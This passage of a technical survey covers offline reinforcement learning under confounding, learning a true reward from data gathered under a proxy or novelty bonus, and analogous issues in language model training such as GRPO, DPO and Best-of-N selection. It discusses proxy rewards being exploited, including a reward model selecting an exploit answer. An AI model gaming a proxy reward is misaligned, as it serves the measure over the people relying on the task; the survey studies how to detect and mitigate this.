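where $T$ is the number of decisions. For $\Gamma = 2$, this is 0.59 with one decision, 0.85 with five and 0.97 with ten. The policy that never takes the first action appears to be worth 0.03 after ten decisions.

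No method can recover the true value from such data without further assumptions. Researchers therefore use sensitivity analysis, in which they assume a limit $\Gamma$ on the strength of the confounding and compute the range of values consistent with the data. When hidden information affects only one decision, Namkoong and colleagues obtain a useful range by training a model with an asymmetric loss. They tested this in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where a hidden condition influenced whether doctors gave antibiotics at the start. In data generated with $\Gamma = 2$, ordinary evaluation overstated the benefit of immediate antibiotics. In data generated with $\Gamma = 5$, their method still showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound no longer showed this at 1.75.

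In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, ordinary evaluation ranked a worse treatment plan above a better one. Under the new bounds, confounding with $\Gamma = 2$ could explain the apparent advantage. Both tests had at most five decisions, and Namkoong and colleagues found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten decisions.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, bound a policy's value in tasks that never end. Their bounds are sharp, meaning every value in the range belongs to some environment that fits the data and the assumed limit on confounding. They assume that the hidden variable doesn't respond to earlier actions, because otherwise the range might have to be exponentially wide. In one test, the behavior policy took an action with probability 1/4 or 3/4 depending on a hidden variable,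 but its choices looked uniformly random in the data. The bounds contained the true value once the assumed limit was 3. The method works only for small numbers of states and evaluates a given policy instead of finding a good one. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use the same kind of limit to choose a policy by its worst-case outcome or its worst-case improvement.

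These methods depend on a realistic limit, and a policy that follows a sensor closely can exceed any limit designers would think to assume. Suppose the robot ignores its sensor 5 percent of the time, so it enters an empty room with probability 0.95 and an occupied one with probability 0.05. The room's average reward in the data is then 0.95. Kallus and Zhou's limit, also written $\Gamma$, is the largest factor by which the hidden variable can shift the odds of an action away from those in the data. For $\Gamma$ up to 19, the lowest value of the room consistent with the data is $1 - 0.025\,(1+\Gamma)$.

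| Assumed $\Gamma$ | Lowest possible value of the meeting room |
|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.6 |
| 19 (the true value) | 0.5 |

An analysis with a limit of 5 would appear to confirm that the room is better than the corridor, when the room is actually worse. If the robot never ignored its sensor, the data would contain no entries into an occupied room, and the lowest possible value would be 1 for every finite limit.

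### Recording what the behavior policy knew

Designers who gather data with a proxy control the behavior policy, so they can store the actual probability with which it chose each action, whereas hospitals can't reconstruct everything a doctor noticed. In the example with 5 percent deviation, the robot enters an empty room in 47.5 percent of episodes, each weighted by 1/0.95, and an occupied one in 2.5 percent, each weighted by 1/0.05. The weighted average reward is 0.5, the correct value, even though the buffer contains no sensor readings. Kallus and Zhou show that the product of such ratios also identifies a policy's value over several steps, although the estimate's variance then grows as before.

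Storing the sensor readings is even better, because the learner can then estimate each action's reward for each reading and average those estimates according to how often each reading occurs. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) develops this approach for policies that cannot use some of the recorded variables once deployed, and combines it with importance weights to make the estimates more reliable.

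Designers can also avoid the problem by giving the behavior policy only the inputs that the deployed policy will have. The proxy reward can still use the motion sensor, as long as the behavior policy can't infer the current reading when it acts. Memory counts as an input, because a behavior policy that remembers seeing people enter the meeting room a minute ago has information that a learner with only the current camera image lacks.

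## Experiments that gather data with one reward and learn another

In four studies from 2021 to 2023, an agent gathered data while pursuing one reward, and a learner trained on those data with another. The data-gathering rewards were novelty bonuses or the rewards of different tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about proxies. They still show which learners can use such data and when those learners fail.

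### Learning a task from an explorer's data

Schäfer and colleagues tested decoupled learning in two small environments. They trained an exploration policy to maximize the true reward plus a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state so far. For this they used A2C (advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy and a value network on the agent's latest steps. They trained a second policy on the true reward alone, using either A2C with importance weights or a deep Q-network (DQN) with a replay buffer.

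The first environment, DeepSea, is a square grid. The agent drops one row at each step and moves left or right. It reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 1, only if it moves right every time. Each move to the right carries a small penalty. An agent that moves at random reaches the goal about once in 1,000 episodes on a grid with 10 rows and about once in a billion on a grid with 30.

In the second, Hallway, the goal is 10, 20 or 30 cells to the right of the start. In some versions the corridor ends at the goal, and in others it continues past the goal for the same distance. The agent gets 1 for first reaching the goal and 1 more for every 10 steps it stays there, and loses 0.01 for each step on which it moves right or stays. In the shortest version, which lasts 20 steps, going to the goal and staying earns 1.8, while going there and then stepping back and forth earns 0.85. A novelty bonus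 discourages staying, because the agent's cell becomes more familiar with every step.

The next table compares the two decoupled learners with a single policy trained on the sum of both rewards, the same method that gathered their data. Each score is averaged over 100 evaluations during training and over five runs, so it reflects both how fast a method learns and how good it becomes. The second number in each Hallway name is the number of cells beyond the goal.

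| Task | One policy, both rewards (A2C) | Decoupled A2C | Decoupled DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSea 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea 24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| DeepSea 30 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Hallway 10-0 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| Hallway 10-10 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Hallway 20-0 | 0.61 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Hallway 20-20 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
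| Hallway 30-0 | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| Hallway 30-30 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Decoupling did not consistently improve scores. Decoupled A2C scored clearly higher than the single policy on four of the eleven tasks and lower on four. The decoupled DQN matched or beat the single policy on four of the five DeepSea tasks but failed on every Hallway task.

On Hallway 10-0, the learner scored −0.13, while the method that gathered the data scored 0.85. The buffer must therefore have held many trips to the goal, so missing data can't explain the learner's low score. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the learner's policy had moved too far from the one that produced the data. Their DQN also used five-step targets without correction, so the targets included the exploration policy's later choices. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes.

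The scores with a stronger bonus suggest that the DQN could find a good policy but not keep it. With a bonus ten times as large on Hallway 10-10, it averaged 1.60 over the five runs at its best evaluation, close to the maximum of 1.8, but its average over all of training was 0.04. The best of 100 evaluations overstates how well the DQN usually performed, but a policy that earns 1.60 has learned to stay at the goal, which the single policy rarely did.

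Decoupled A2C seems to have failed differently, by reaching the goal on the two shortest tasks and then stepping back and forth instead of staying there. Its return of 0.84 on those tasks is almost exactly what that behavior earns. Schäfer and colleagues presume that agents rarely discover the benefit of staying because each step spent staying is penalized. In most Hallway tasks, some runs of decoupled A2C did learn to stay, but not consistently.

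Separate policies helped most clearly when the bonus was too large. These are the average scores on Hallway 10-10 for different weights $\lambda$ on the bonus.

| Weight $\lambda$ | One policy, both rewards (A2C) | Decoupled A2C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 100 | −0.09 | 0.80 |

At a bonus weight of 100, the single policy pursued novelty and ignored the goal, but a second policy trained on its data scored 0.80. On DeepSea 10 with the same weight, the single policy scored 0.17, decoupled A2C 0.58 and the decoupled DQN 0.88. Decoupling is meant to protect learning from a large bonus in this way, but it doesn't help when the bonus is too small to make the agent explore. At a weight of 0.01, the decoupled learner did worse than the single policy.

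### When the two policies drift apart

Decoupled A2C trailed the single policy by 0.29 on DeepSea 14. Schäfer and colleagues found that some drops in its return appeared to coincide with unstable importance weights. Clipping the weights with Retrace gave similar results.

In these experiments, the exploration policy also received the true reward, which kept the two policies relatively close. Schäfer and colleagues ran a smaller test, with three runs of 20,000 episodes per task, that rewarded the exploration policy only for novelty, and the policies diverged further. On DeepSea 10, the second policy still solved the task, even though the exploration policy never earned high returns. On Hallway 20-20, the second policy did worse than when the exploration policy also received the true reward.

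Novelty agrees with the task better in DeepSea than in Hallway. In DeepSea, the goal is in a far corner that an agent looking for new states will eventually visit, and the episode ends there. In Hallway, the same agent would walk past the goal. Hallway is therefore closer to having a proxy that conflicts with the true reward, and it is where learning suffered.

To bring the learner's policy and the exploration policy closer together, Schäfer and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. They applied the penalty to the learner, a matching one to the exploration policy, and both together. The penalties kept the policies close and made returns less variable in both tasks, even when novelty alone guided exploration.

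A penalty on the learner is a form of pessimism, so it pulls the learner toward whatever the exploration policy does. A penalty on the exploration policy makes the data more relevant to the learner but restricts how widely the agent explores. If a proxy replaced the bonus, penalizing the learner would lead it to adopt some of the behavior the proxy rewards, while penalizing the exploration policy would let the learner correct some of its own mistakes.

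*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) introduces DEEP, a method that trains a task policy on the true reward alone and an exploration policy on the novelty bonus alone. Both policies directly affect which data the agent gathers, because in each state it takes an action with probability proportional to the product of the probabilities that the two policies give that action.

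Suppose the two-turn example used this rule, with the proxy's policy as the exploration policy. If the learner gives "right" a probability of 0.9 and the proxy's policy gives it 0.05, the products are 0.045 for "right" and 0.095 for "left", so the agent goes right 32 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The learner can also block useful exploration. If it wrongly gives "right" a probability of 0.01, the agent goes right only 16 percent of the time, even when the exploration policy gives it 0.95. Whitney and colleagues therefore recommend algorithms such as SAC that keep the task policy fairly random.

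The experiments compared plain SAC, SAC with the bonus added to its reward, and SAC with DEEP on four standard control tasks. Each task also had a harder version, with sparse rewards and a narrower range of starting states. On the standard versions, adding the bonus to the reward substantially hurt performance on two tasks and made no difference on the other two, while DEEP did as well as plain SAC or slightly better. On the harder versions, DEEP learned fastest, while adding the bonus to the reward helped on two tasks and hurt on two. Each result comes from eight runs.

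Separating the policies seems to matter more than separating the value estimates. In another variant, Whitney and colleagues learned separate values for the two rewards but trained one policy to maximize their sum. This variant never did better than adding the bonus to the reward.

DEEP did this without a pessimistic learner, probably because the task policy influences every action, so the agent often tries the actions that the learner overestimates. The tandem experiments are consistent with this explanation, since the passive agent caught up once half of its data were its own. DEEP does not explore best in every environment. When the goal was very small and close to the start, plain SAC found it sooner, because random movements stay near the start while DEEP seeks out new places.

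### Retraining once exploration is over

In *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) finish exploration before training the final policy. Their method, OOO (offline-to-online-to-offline), usually starts by training an exploration policy on existing data. That policy keeps learning as it interacts with the environment, maximizing the true reward plus a novelty bonus. OOO then trains a new policy from scratch on all the data, using a pessimistic algorithm and only the true reward.

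In a small navigation task, a wall separates a point-shaped agent from its goal, and all 100 demonstrations take the long way over the wall. The shortest path over the wall is about 2.0 units long, and the shortest path under it is about 1.1. Fine-tuning with the pessimistic algorithm IQL and no bonus keeps the agent near the demonstrations, so it never learns the shorter route.

With a large bonus, the agent explores widely and sometimes reaches the goal by going under the wall, but never along the best path. Its own policy becomes worse than one trained without a bonus, because it favors visiting new places over reaching the goal. An IQL policy later trained on the same data with only the true reward finds the best path by joining good sections of different episodes.

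Mark and colleagues then tested OOO on six simulated manipulation tasks, three with a many-jointed hand and three in a kitchen. The scores are averages of five runs.

| Task | IQL | OOO with IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Relocate an object with the hand | 23 | 61 |
| Open a door with the hand | 84 | 94 |
| Turn a pen with the hand | 97 | 97 |
| Kitchen, partial | 85 | 99 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 63 | 85 |
| Kitchen, complete | 48 | 70 |
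| Average | 66.7 | 84.3 |

With Cal-QL, another pessimistic algorithm, on a smaller budget of 250,000 steps, OOO raised the average score from 65.6 to 75 but lowered the score on the partial kitchen task from 85 to 71.6.

OOO adds an exploration bonus to plain IQL and then trains a separate policy on the collected data. To isolate the effect of the second step, Mark and colleagues compared this policy with the exploration policy that gathered the data. On the relocation task, the exploration policy did worse than plain IQL, but the separate policy did better than plain IQL, so the bonus had improved the data.

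The gains were larger on tasks that required more exploration. In one task, the demonstrations stopped after 20 steps, when the hand had at most begun to grasp a hammer, so none showed the hammer hitting the nail. IQL scored 6 and OOO scored 104. In a maze for a four-legged robot, with all data near the goal removed, IQL scored 0 and OOO scored 21. On two locomotion tasks with sparse rewards, training started without any data and used RLPD, an online learning algorithm, as the base method.

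| Task | RLPD | RLPD with the bonus | OOO with RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 0% | 18% | 48% |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 0% | 37% | 98% |

The figures are the share of attempts that reached the goal. In some runs the retrained policy reached the goal even though the exploration policy had not. Mark and colleagues had to increase the weight on the bonus and sample rewarded transitions more often to get these results, so the comparison involves more than removing the bonus from the learning target.

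One of three further experiments on why retraining helps found that the novelty bonus didn't fade during the available interaction. It stayed above zero on the relocation task and grew in the robot maze, so a single policy would have kept trading task performance for novelty.

Mark and colleagues tested whether OOO's gain came only from training a new network, which avoids a problem where a network can fit its early data so closely that it learns poorly from later data. They retrained a policy from scratch but left the bonus in its reward, and it did much worse than OOO. This is direct evidence that removing the data-gathering reward from the target matters.

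The last experiment replaced IQL with TD3, which is only mildly pessimistic. On the robot maze and the relocation task, TD3 failed to learn a useful policy from the same data that IQL had succeeded with, and its value estimates exploded. Correct labels and a separate policy were therefore not enough to learn a useful policy on these tasks.

OOO needs more computation than ordinary training, and Mark and colleagues note that its results can be sensitive to the settings of the final stage. With Cal-QL, they sometimes used a smaller network or stopped training early when they saw signs of overfitting. They chose these changes without further interaction with the environment, as designers working from a fixed buffer would also have to.

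### Data gathered for another task

Except in the small test with novelty alone, the experiments so far gathered data with rewards that included the true reward in some form. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) gathered data without any task reward, labeled each transition with the reward of a chosen task, and trained an offline learner on the result. They called this procedure ExORL (exploratory data for offline RL). They tried nine ways of gathering data and five learners on simulated robots, with a standard budget of one million steps and ten runs for each result.

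For comparison, they also trained a TD3 agent on one task, kept its replay buffer and relabeled the transitions for other tasks. This is the experiment closest to gathering data under a misleading proxy, because the agent was improving at a different task while it collected the data.

One such buffer came from teaching a two-legged robot to stand. Yarats and colleagues used it to train TD3 on standing, walking, running and flipping, and compared the results with those from data that a novelty-seeking algorithm called Proto had gathered on the same robot. Average performance over the four tasks was 106 percent higher with Proto's data. The learner, the reward labels and the robot were the same, so the difference came from the data alone.

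The experiments also gathered data with the sum of a task reward and Proto's novelty bonus. A learner could learn to walk from data gathered with the mixed reward for standing, but data gathered with the mixed reward for running forward were much less useful for learning to run backward. Data gathered without the bonus did not transfer in either case.

Yarats and colleagues explain the contrast by the overlap between tasks. A robot has to stand in order to walk, so an agent practicing standing visits many of the states it would need for walking. Running forward and running backward, however, take the robot through quite different states. The comparison suggests that a designer can judge a proxy better by whether it leads the agent to the states that the best behavior under the true reward would visit than by how well the two rewards agree on average.

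Mixing exploratory data with task data after collection also helped. Yarats and colleagues kept the dataset at one million transitions and varied the share that came from exploration without a task reward. On tasks whose rewards hadn't guided the original data collection, TD3 did nearly as well with 25 percent exploratory data as with 100 percent. Even on the original task, TD3 needed only a fairly small share of exploratory data to match TD3+BC, its pessimistic version, trained on task data alone.

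The concentrability coefficient helps explain why a quarter can be enough. If a share $u$ of the episodes comes from exploration, every pair appears in the mixture at least $u$ times as often as in the exploratory data alone. For any policy $\pi$, therefore,

$$C_\pi^{\text{mixed}} \;\le\; \frac{C_\pi^{\text{exploratory}}}{u}.$$

If a quarter of the data is exploratory, the coefficient is at most four times that of a fully exploratory dataset, however narrow the rest of the data is. In the two-turn example, the best policy's coefficient is 400 with data gathered under the proxy, 4 with data gathered by random choices, and 15.5 with a mixture of the two in which 25 percent of episodes are random.

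TD3+BC and plain imitation gained much less from the mixtures. Yarats and colleagues point out that an algorithm designed to stay near the behavior policy can perform poorly when the data mix several kinds of behavior, few of which serve the task. The same happens in the example, where "right" is still only 0.19 times as common as "left" at turn 1 with 25 percent random episodes. Discrete BCQ, with its threshold of 0.3, therefore still excludes "right", and would include it only if the share of random episodes reached about 40 percent. An unrestricted tabular learner would need just one "down", which appears about once in every 16 episodes.

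More exploration can produce worse training data. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, data from random movements gave better results than data from any of the eight exploration algorithms. Those algorithms sent the arm outside its workspace, where there was little reward, while random movements kept it near its starting position. On a harder running task, none of the exploratory datasets brought the learner close to the best known performance. Yarats and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms not exploring high-reward states enough.

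Larger datasets generally improved the results, but for running with the two-legged robot, the gains had begun to level off by ten million transitions, before the learner reached the best performance. Dropping the early part of the buffer made the learner worse, so a designer who discards an agent's early transitions because the agent still behaved poorly may lose useful variety.

### When pessimism is necessary

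The two largest studies seem to disagree. Yarats and colleagues found that plain TD3 usually beat three pessimistic algorithms on exploratory data, but Mark and colleagues found that TD3 failed where a pessimistic algorithm succeeded. Discussing the earlier result, Mark and colleagues suggest that pessimism is unnecessary when the data cover the environment well, which is harder in large environments like theirs.

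The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparisons in the study by Yarats and colleagues. TD3+BC was the strongest learner on data gathered for one task only, but plain TD3 did better on exploratory data from the same robots. Plain TD3 also did better on data gathered with both a task reward and a novelty bonus, and it gained more as the exploratory share of a mixture rose. Only the data changed in these comparisons, so differences between the robots or the implementations can't explain the reversal.

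In Mark and colleagues' robot maze experiment, where TD3 failed, the novelty bonus was still growing when data gathering ended. This fits the same explanation, because it suggests that the agent was still finding unfamiliar states. The growth is only a rough sign of poor coverage, since the method rescales the bonus during training, which can keep it from shrinking.

Data with broad coverage would also leave fewer missing actions for a plain learner to overestimate. A pessimistic learner would still avoid good actions that are uncommon in the data, which would hurt its performance most when the average behavior in the data is random or serves another purpose.

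Other differences between the studies could still have contributed to the conflict:

- The pessimistic algorithms were not the same. Yarats and colleagues tested TD3+BC, CQL and a method based on filtered imitation, but not IQL, which had succeeded for Mark and colleagues. IQL avoids untried actions without having to stay near the average action.
- Yarats and colleagues tuned their offline algorithms on data from a single task. Settings chosen for narrow data may be too cautious for broad data, and new settings might have reduced TD3's lead.
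- TD3 may simply be unsuited to the harder tasks. Even when it gathered its own data with a novelty bonus, it scored 1 on the relocation task and 0 in the robot maze. In a simpler maze for a point-shaped agent, it scored 233, compared with 217 for OOO.
- The training lengths differed. Yarats and colleagues used 500,000 updates, and Mark and colleagues trained their final IQL policies for two million. In the tandem experiments, further training on the same data made a passive learner worse.

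Coverage is therefore the best-supported explanation, but neither study isolates its effect on the harder tasks. An experiment could do so by replacing growing shares of the robot-maze buffer with broader data and training TD3 and IQL on each version. If coverage is responsible, TD3 should recover at some point and then outperform more conservative learners such as IQL.

In the robot arm experiment, random movements covered few places but included many different actions in each. Plain TD3 may depend more on that local variety than on how much of the environment the agent has seen. A proxy policy that has become confident produces little of this variety, even if the agent travels widely, so a designer using data from such a policy should begin with a pessimistic learner.

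The failure is at least partly visible during training. If the highest possible return is 1 and the average value estimate in a batch rises to 50, the estimates must be wrong. A designer can train a plain learner and a pessimistic one on the same buffer, without collecting new data, and check both for impossible values. Estimates within the possible range don't prove that the policy is good.

### How these rewards differ from a proxy

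None of the four studies gathered data with a learned model of human judgment or any other deliberately flawed measure of the task the learner was meant to perform.

| Study | What guided the behavior | Did the true reward influence the behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues, main tests | True reward plus novelty | Yes |
| Schäfer and colleagues, smaller test | Novelty | No, without the KL penalty on the exploration policy |
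| Whitney and colleagues | Product of a task policy and a novelty policy | Yes, through the task policy |
| Mark and colleagues | True reward plus novelty | Yes |
| Yarats and colleagues | Novelty, another task's reward, or both | No, when the learner trained on a new task |

A novelty bonus is an easier test case than a fixed proxy because it shrinks as the agent returns to the same places. After the office robot has spent $N = 10{,}000$ steps at the drafty door, a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for being there has dropped to 0.01, while the dirt counter still gives a reward of 1 per step. A novelty bonus therefore tends to add transitions that the buffer lacks, while a proxy can keep adding transitions from the same few places. Good results with novelty bonuses are evidence that an agent can learn one reward from data gathered under another, but not that a fixed proxy would gather data of similar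 quality.

The reward of another task is a better comparison in this respect, because it stays fixed and leads to narrow data. Learning to run backward from data on running forward may even be harder than learning from data gathered under a typical proxy, because the two goals conflict from the first step. A proxy usually agrees with the true reward over much of the agent's behavior and differs from it in situations the designers haven't identified. As the agent gets better at earning proxy reward, it may spend more time in those situations. With correct labels, the learner would then learn that the exploited behavior is bad, but the buffer might contain few examples of what to do instead.

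In all four studies, the true reward was also freely available for every transition. When the true reward is hard to obtain, the learner has labels for only a small part of the buffer. The experiments don't show how decoupled learning compares with other uses of limited labels, such as correcting the proxy. Ye and Benton used a learned grader, but they trained the policy on it directly instead of using it only to gather data.

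A direct test would use a proxy with known flaws and give every method the same number of true-reward labels. It would compare a policy trained on the sum of both rewards with a separate learner trained on data gathered under the proxy, then add increasing numbers of exploratory episodes or the learner's own episodes to the buffer. Running each learner with and without pessimism would show whether it fails because it overestimates the value of some actions or because good behavior is missing from the data.

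## The same biases in language model training

Many language models learn to solve math and coding problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program called a verifier checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The verifier's result is the true reward. A proxy can affect which answers reach the verifier. For example, scores from a reward model trained on human judgments can determine which answers are checked, or scores for individual steps can determine which partial answers the model continues.

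### How closely the settings match

The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding a token to a text always gives the same new text, so the transition is not random. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the whole answer as a single action. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does the same, with a reference model as the behavior policy and several answers per prompt.

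For a single prompt and answer, this mapping is exact. Some value-based learners can combine the first half of one trajectory with the second half of another when both pass through the same state. Two different openings of an answer never lead to the same state, so a learner can combine answers this way only through shared parameters. A good answer that needs several unlikely tokens is therefore as rare as a long run of choices against the proxy.

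Other parts of the comparison are only analogies:

- A base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, imitates text and doesn't pursue a proxy reward. It still limits which answers appear.
- Most language model training adjusts the policy directly and never takes a maximum over estimated values, so the extrapolation error of Q-learning doesn't arise in the same form.
- The learner usually writes the answers itself, so it tests its own mistakes. A proxy typically selects among the learner's answers instead of acting in its place.
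- An agent that uses tools also receives their output, which can be random or depend on hidden information.

Selection also complicates importance weights. The stored token probabilities measure how likely the model was to generate an answer, but they don't include how likely the reward model was to keep it.

### Coverage as the chance of a good answer

Suppose the sampling policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. A policy that gives only the correct answers, in the same proportions, has a concentrability coefficient of $1/p$. For a single prompt, good coverage therefore means a high enough chance of a correct answer.

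Across many prompts, the average can hide gaps. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure them with the coverage profile

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where $\pi$ is a good policy and $\hat\pi$ is the model. It is the share of the good policy's answers that the model gives at least $N$ times less often. They prove that a small $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is necessary and sufficient for success with about $N$ samples when a correct reward picks the best one.

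The usual training loss can fail to show whether a model has good coverage, meaning that it gives good answers enough probability for sampling to find them. Suppose each prompt has one good answer. Model A gives it probability 0.1 on 90 percent of prompts and 0.0001 on the rest, while model B gives it probability 0.05 on every prompt. Their average log losses differ by less than 0.003, but with 100 samples per prompt, A finds the good answer on 90 percent of prompts and B on 99 percent. In a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that coverage could get worse during training even as the model's distribution moved steadily closer to the data's. They note that the need for coverage is less well understood for reinforcement learning than for picking the best of several samples.

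### Groups without a success

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the others. If one of 16 answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about 3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every $r_i$ equals $\bar r$, every advantage is 0, and the group has no effect on the policy gradient. The same happens when all 16 are correct.

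The chance that a group contains at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{16}$.

| Success probability $p$ | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Groups needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 19 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 188 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 1,873 |

One response is to reward intermediate steps as well as outcomes. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, adds a process reward because it is the only signal within groups whose outcomes are all the same. The agents can then learn from these groups, but their training reward again includes a proxy.

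A model can also learn from failures if the method doesn't subtract the group's average reward. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90 percent of the time, other wrong answers 9.9 percent and the correct one 0.1 percent. With rewards of −1 for wrong and +1 for correct, training makes the common wrong answer less likely. If its probability falls to 45 percent and the others grow in proportion, the correct answer rises to 0.55 percent, and the share of groups with a correct answer rises from 1.6 to 8.4 percent. In a real network, the other answers may not grow in proportion, because all the answers share parameters.

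### Learning what the base model rarely samples

If training can only reinforce sampled answers, the base model might limit what the trained model can solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on math, code and visual problems, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

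The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percent at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large $k$.

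By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. This matches the coverage argument, although they compared only one model trained on another model's reasoning.

Pass@k can fall even if a model learns to solve new problems, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. A problem that the model solves one time in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on it can't raise that figure but can make the model's answers less varied. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter math model, sampling eight answers per problem. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3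 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in this training, but more problems stopped being solvable. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This requires a method that learns from failures, since pure group-relative training would ignore groups of answers that all failed.

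The result doesn't prove that training created answers the base model could never give, because a model with a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Training can also make a rare answer common by teaching the model its parts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves solvable sub-tasks and combines them into solutions that the base model lacked. If a problem has ten independent steps and the model has a 50 percent chance of getting each one right, it solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. If training on easier problems raises that chance to 90 percent, the model solves the problem about 35 percent of the time, even though its training never included a full solution to it.

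The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to being able to do the task. This is more convincing than a fixed limit, because training needs a first success but also changes the policy that has to produce it. The results of Yue and colleagues apply to the training methods and models of early 2025, and the researchers suggest that longer training or multi-turn interaction might change them.

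### Preference data from a fixed model

The offline version of the problem appears when designers train a language model on stored comparisons between answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other, without sampling from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains the language model on its own answers, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

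Song and colleagues show how DPO can fail when the reference model doesn't cover every answer. Suppose the reference model gives each of two equally good answers half of the time and never gives a third. DPO treats the log ratio between an answer's new and old probability as its reward. If that reward is too low by 0.1 for both answers, each has a probability of $0.5\,e^{-0.1} = 0.452$. The remaining 9.5 percent goes to the third answer, which never appears in the data. This resembles extrapolation error, but the untried answer gains probability directly rather than through a high estimated value.

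According to the theory, DPO needs the reference model to cover all policies, while RLHF needs it to cover only those close to it. Song and colleagues created HyPO by adding the missing penalty to DPO, computing it from new answers that need no labels. They tested HyPO on summarizing online posts, with three runs per model.

| Model size | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | Distance from the reference model (KL) |
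|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The learner's own samples can thus be useful even when the true reward is too expensive to measure on them. But the penalty, like pessimism, protects against answers missing from the data without identifying which of them are good.

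### Selecting answers with a reward model

In Best-of-N sampling, a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss relative to a good policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and apart from constants, it is at most

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

once $N$ is large enough. Here $C$ is the good policy's average probability ratio to the base model, and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers. More samples make a good answer more likely to be among the candidates, but also make it more likely that one of them exploits an error in the reward model.

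For example, suppose a model answers correctly 10 percent of the time and gives a particular wrong answer 1 percent of the time. The reward model scores that wrong answer highest, correct answers next, and all other wrong answers lowest.

| Answers to choose from, $N$ | Chance that the selected answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 23 | 73% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

A user who is given the selected answer gets the exploit. A verifier correctly gives the exploit a reward of 0, but at $N = 500$ the data contain fewer correct answers than they would without selection. A group of 16 selected answers has a 10 percent chance of including a correct one, compared with 81 percent for 16 unselected answers. Training on the verifier's reward instead of the proxy therefore removes the reward error but leaves a coverage error, because the proxy still determines which answers enter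 the data.

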